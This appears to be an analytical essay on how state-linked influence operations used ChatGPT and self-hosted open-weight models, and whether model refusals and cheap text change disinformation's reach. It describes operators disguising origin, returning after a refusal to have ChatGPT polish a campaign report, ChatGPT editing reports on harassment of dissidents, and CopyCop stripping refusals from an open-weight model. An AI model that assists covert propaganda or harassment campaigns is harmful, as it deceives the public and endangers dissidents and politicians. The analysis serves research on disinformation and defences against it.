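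The operators also told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. Many people who write in a second language want to sound like native speakers, so this request was not a clear warning. The operators were trying to avoid mistakes like one in an article on their website, which called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, probably because of a literal machine translation.

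Some content did not need to be false to mislead readers. The Data Center Bandwagon accounts posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. The comments were misleading because people working for a Chinese company, probably on government contracts, were posing as ordinary Americans. A model can't detect that from a request for a short comment about electricity prices, and even perfect fact-checking would often let the comment through.

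### When the model refused

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints from people posing as foreign residents and accusations that she had far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

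OpenAI found posts online that matched the report, including a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". The hashtag first appeared in awkward Japanese, and a more idiomatic version followed in November. Hardly anyone saw the campaign. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

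ChatGPT's refusal to help with the planning therefore didn't stop the campaign. It may have made the campaign less effective, but nobody knows whether ChatGPT's help would have improved the hashtag. The removal of the accounts and their lack of followers are more obvious reasons for the failure. ChatGPT also continued to edit the user's reports on other operations, including some that described the harassment of dissidents.

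Refusals were also inconsistent in the 2026 cases. ChatGPT refused the Data Center Bandwagon accounts' requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. But according to OpenAI, a second Chinese group generated large batches of comments, some harassing dissidents and others repeating antisemitic tropes. The group also generated text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. OpenAI does not publish the requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording, the language or chance explains the difference.

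These cases probably miss some of the effect of refusals, because if a refusal makes someone give up, there is no campaign for investigators to find. But stricter refusals can also make campaigns harder to detect if they push operators to models that nobody monitors. OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign because the user kept returning to ChatGPT, and it uncovered the Burke Institute by following posts that ChatGPT had written.

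### An operation that ran its own model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and the developer can't see their requests or ban them. The best-documented operation to exploit this is CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, a Russian network of false news sites with technical links to DC Weekly.

According to the US Treasury's December 2024 press release *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built its own server for its AI tools to avoid depending on foreign hosting companies, which would have blocked it. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the server, a network of at least 100 websites and the rent of the apartment that housed the server.

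Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the CopyCop network very likely used altered versions of an American open-weight model instead of a commercial service. It attributes the websites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, working with the Center and the GRU. Dougan had earlier denied that his sites were part of a Russian operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

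The network set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. A group of them posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. Refusals by OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would not have affected this in any language.

Running its own model still had drawbacks. Some published articles contained the model's remarks about its instructions, including one that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. But DC Weekly had published similar remarks when it used OpenAI's model, so careless editing must be part of the explanation.

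At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan also complained that none of the available models was very good at amplifying Russian news, and said that models needed training from a Russian perspective. He was objecting to what he saw as Western bias, which is a different obstacle from refusal and may be harder to remove. A model trained mostly on Western reporting can comply with a request for a pro-Russian article and still produce one that only weakly supports Russia's position.

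The two Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report disguised their location to use ChatGPT, even though free Chinese open-weight models were available to them. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. It may have written better English or been more convenient. In either case, losing access would have hindered them at least a little.

### Whether cheap text widens disinformation

Goldstein and colleagues describe the common fear that models will let propagandists mass-produce text at low cost. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, the World Economic Forum called manipulated and falsified information the greatest short-term global threat in a 2024 report, and said AI-made content plays a role in magnifying it. The paper adds that people tend to find a claim more credible when they have seen it before, and that a model can reword one message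 endlessly to make the repetition less obvious.

Language models save propaganda operations labour. Williams and colleagues note that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, around the 2016 US election. CopyCop's sites published over 19,000 articles a month in 2024, or roughly 4,400 a week, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. The comparison overstates the savings, since the Agency's staff also made memes and ran fake personas, while CopyCop mostly rewrote other people's news.

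Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, argued that such gains matter much less than people fear. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before chatbots, and most people see few of them. Those who consume a lot tend to seek them out, and they can already find more than they could read. On this view, demand and distribution limit disinformation, and better or more plentiful writing changes little because crude falsehoods already satisfy those who want them.

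The Fish Food operation provides a small natural test of the argument about distribution. A user generated seven posts with a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The texts differed, but the same model wrote them all at once, so differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

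Other evidence also suggests that most of these operations' content gets little engagement. One Chinese unit reported making more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments, and it had an incentive to make its work look successful. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (Recorded Future, 2024) found that CopyCop's AI-generated content got little amplification on social media. Recorded Future's later report describes high engagement with the network's specially prepared stories, such as fake interviews with whistleblowers, which friendly influencers promoted. But of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, 29 had not yet carried any such story or been mentioned on social media.

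Still, easily produced text can help an operation get published. Much of the No Bell material appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. News websites in several African countries published them, which gave the operation access to readers it had failed to attract on Facebook. An editor would probably have rejected the same arguments in broken English. Some of the Trolling Stone articles also got into regional news outlets in Argentina, although users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay did much of the work.

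Low costs also make exposure less damaging. Recorded Future published its first report on CopyCop on May 9, 2024, and the network registered 120 new websites between May 10 and 12. A model can fill these sites with plausible news almost immediately, while a staff of writers would need weeks. Most of the new sites may never attract readers, but the operators need only a few that look established when they have a story to plant.

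Operations have spread into languages that their staff may not speak, as the supply argument predicts. But no published figures show how many people read CopyCop's Swahili, Turkish or Ukrainian pages, so the pages' existence is not evidence of influence. Micah Hanks reports in The Debrief that Goldstein has given a similar warning against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI.

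The sceptics' case is also weakest for smaller languages. The claim that readers already have more falsehood than they want is plausible for English but much less certain for a language with little news, true or false. Macko and colleagues cite work arguing that the wider debate overlooks risks in these settings. They can't test this with their own measurements, because they compared only languages with at least 1,000 posts in a collection that depends on fact-checkers. Where few fact-checkers work, a successful false story may never enter the collection.
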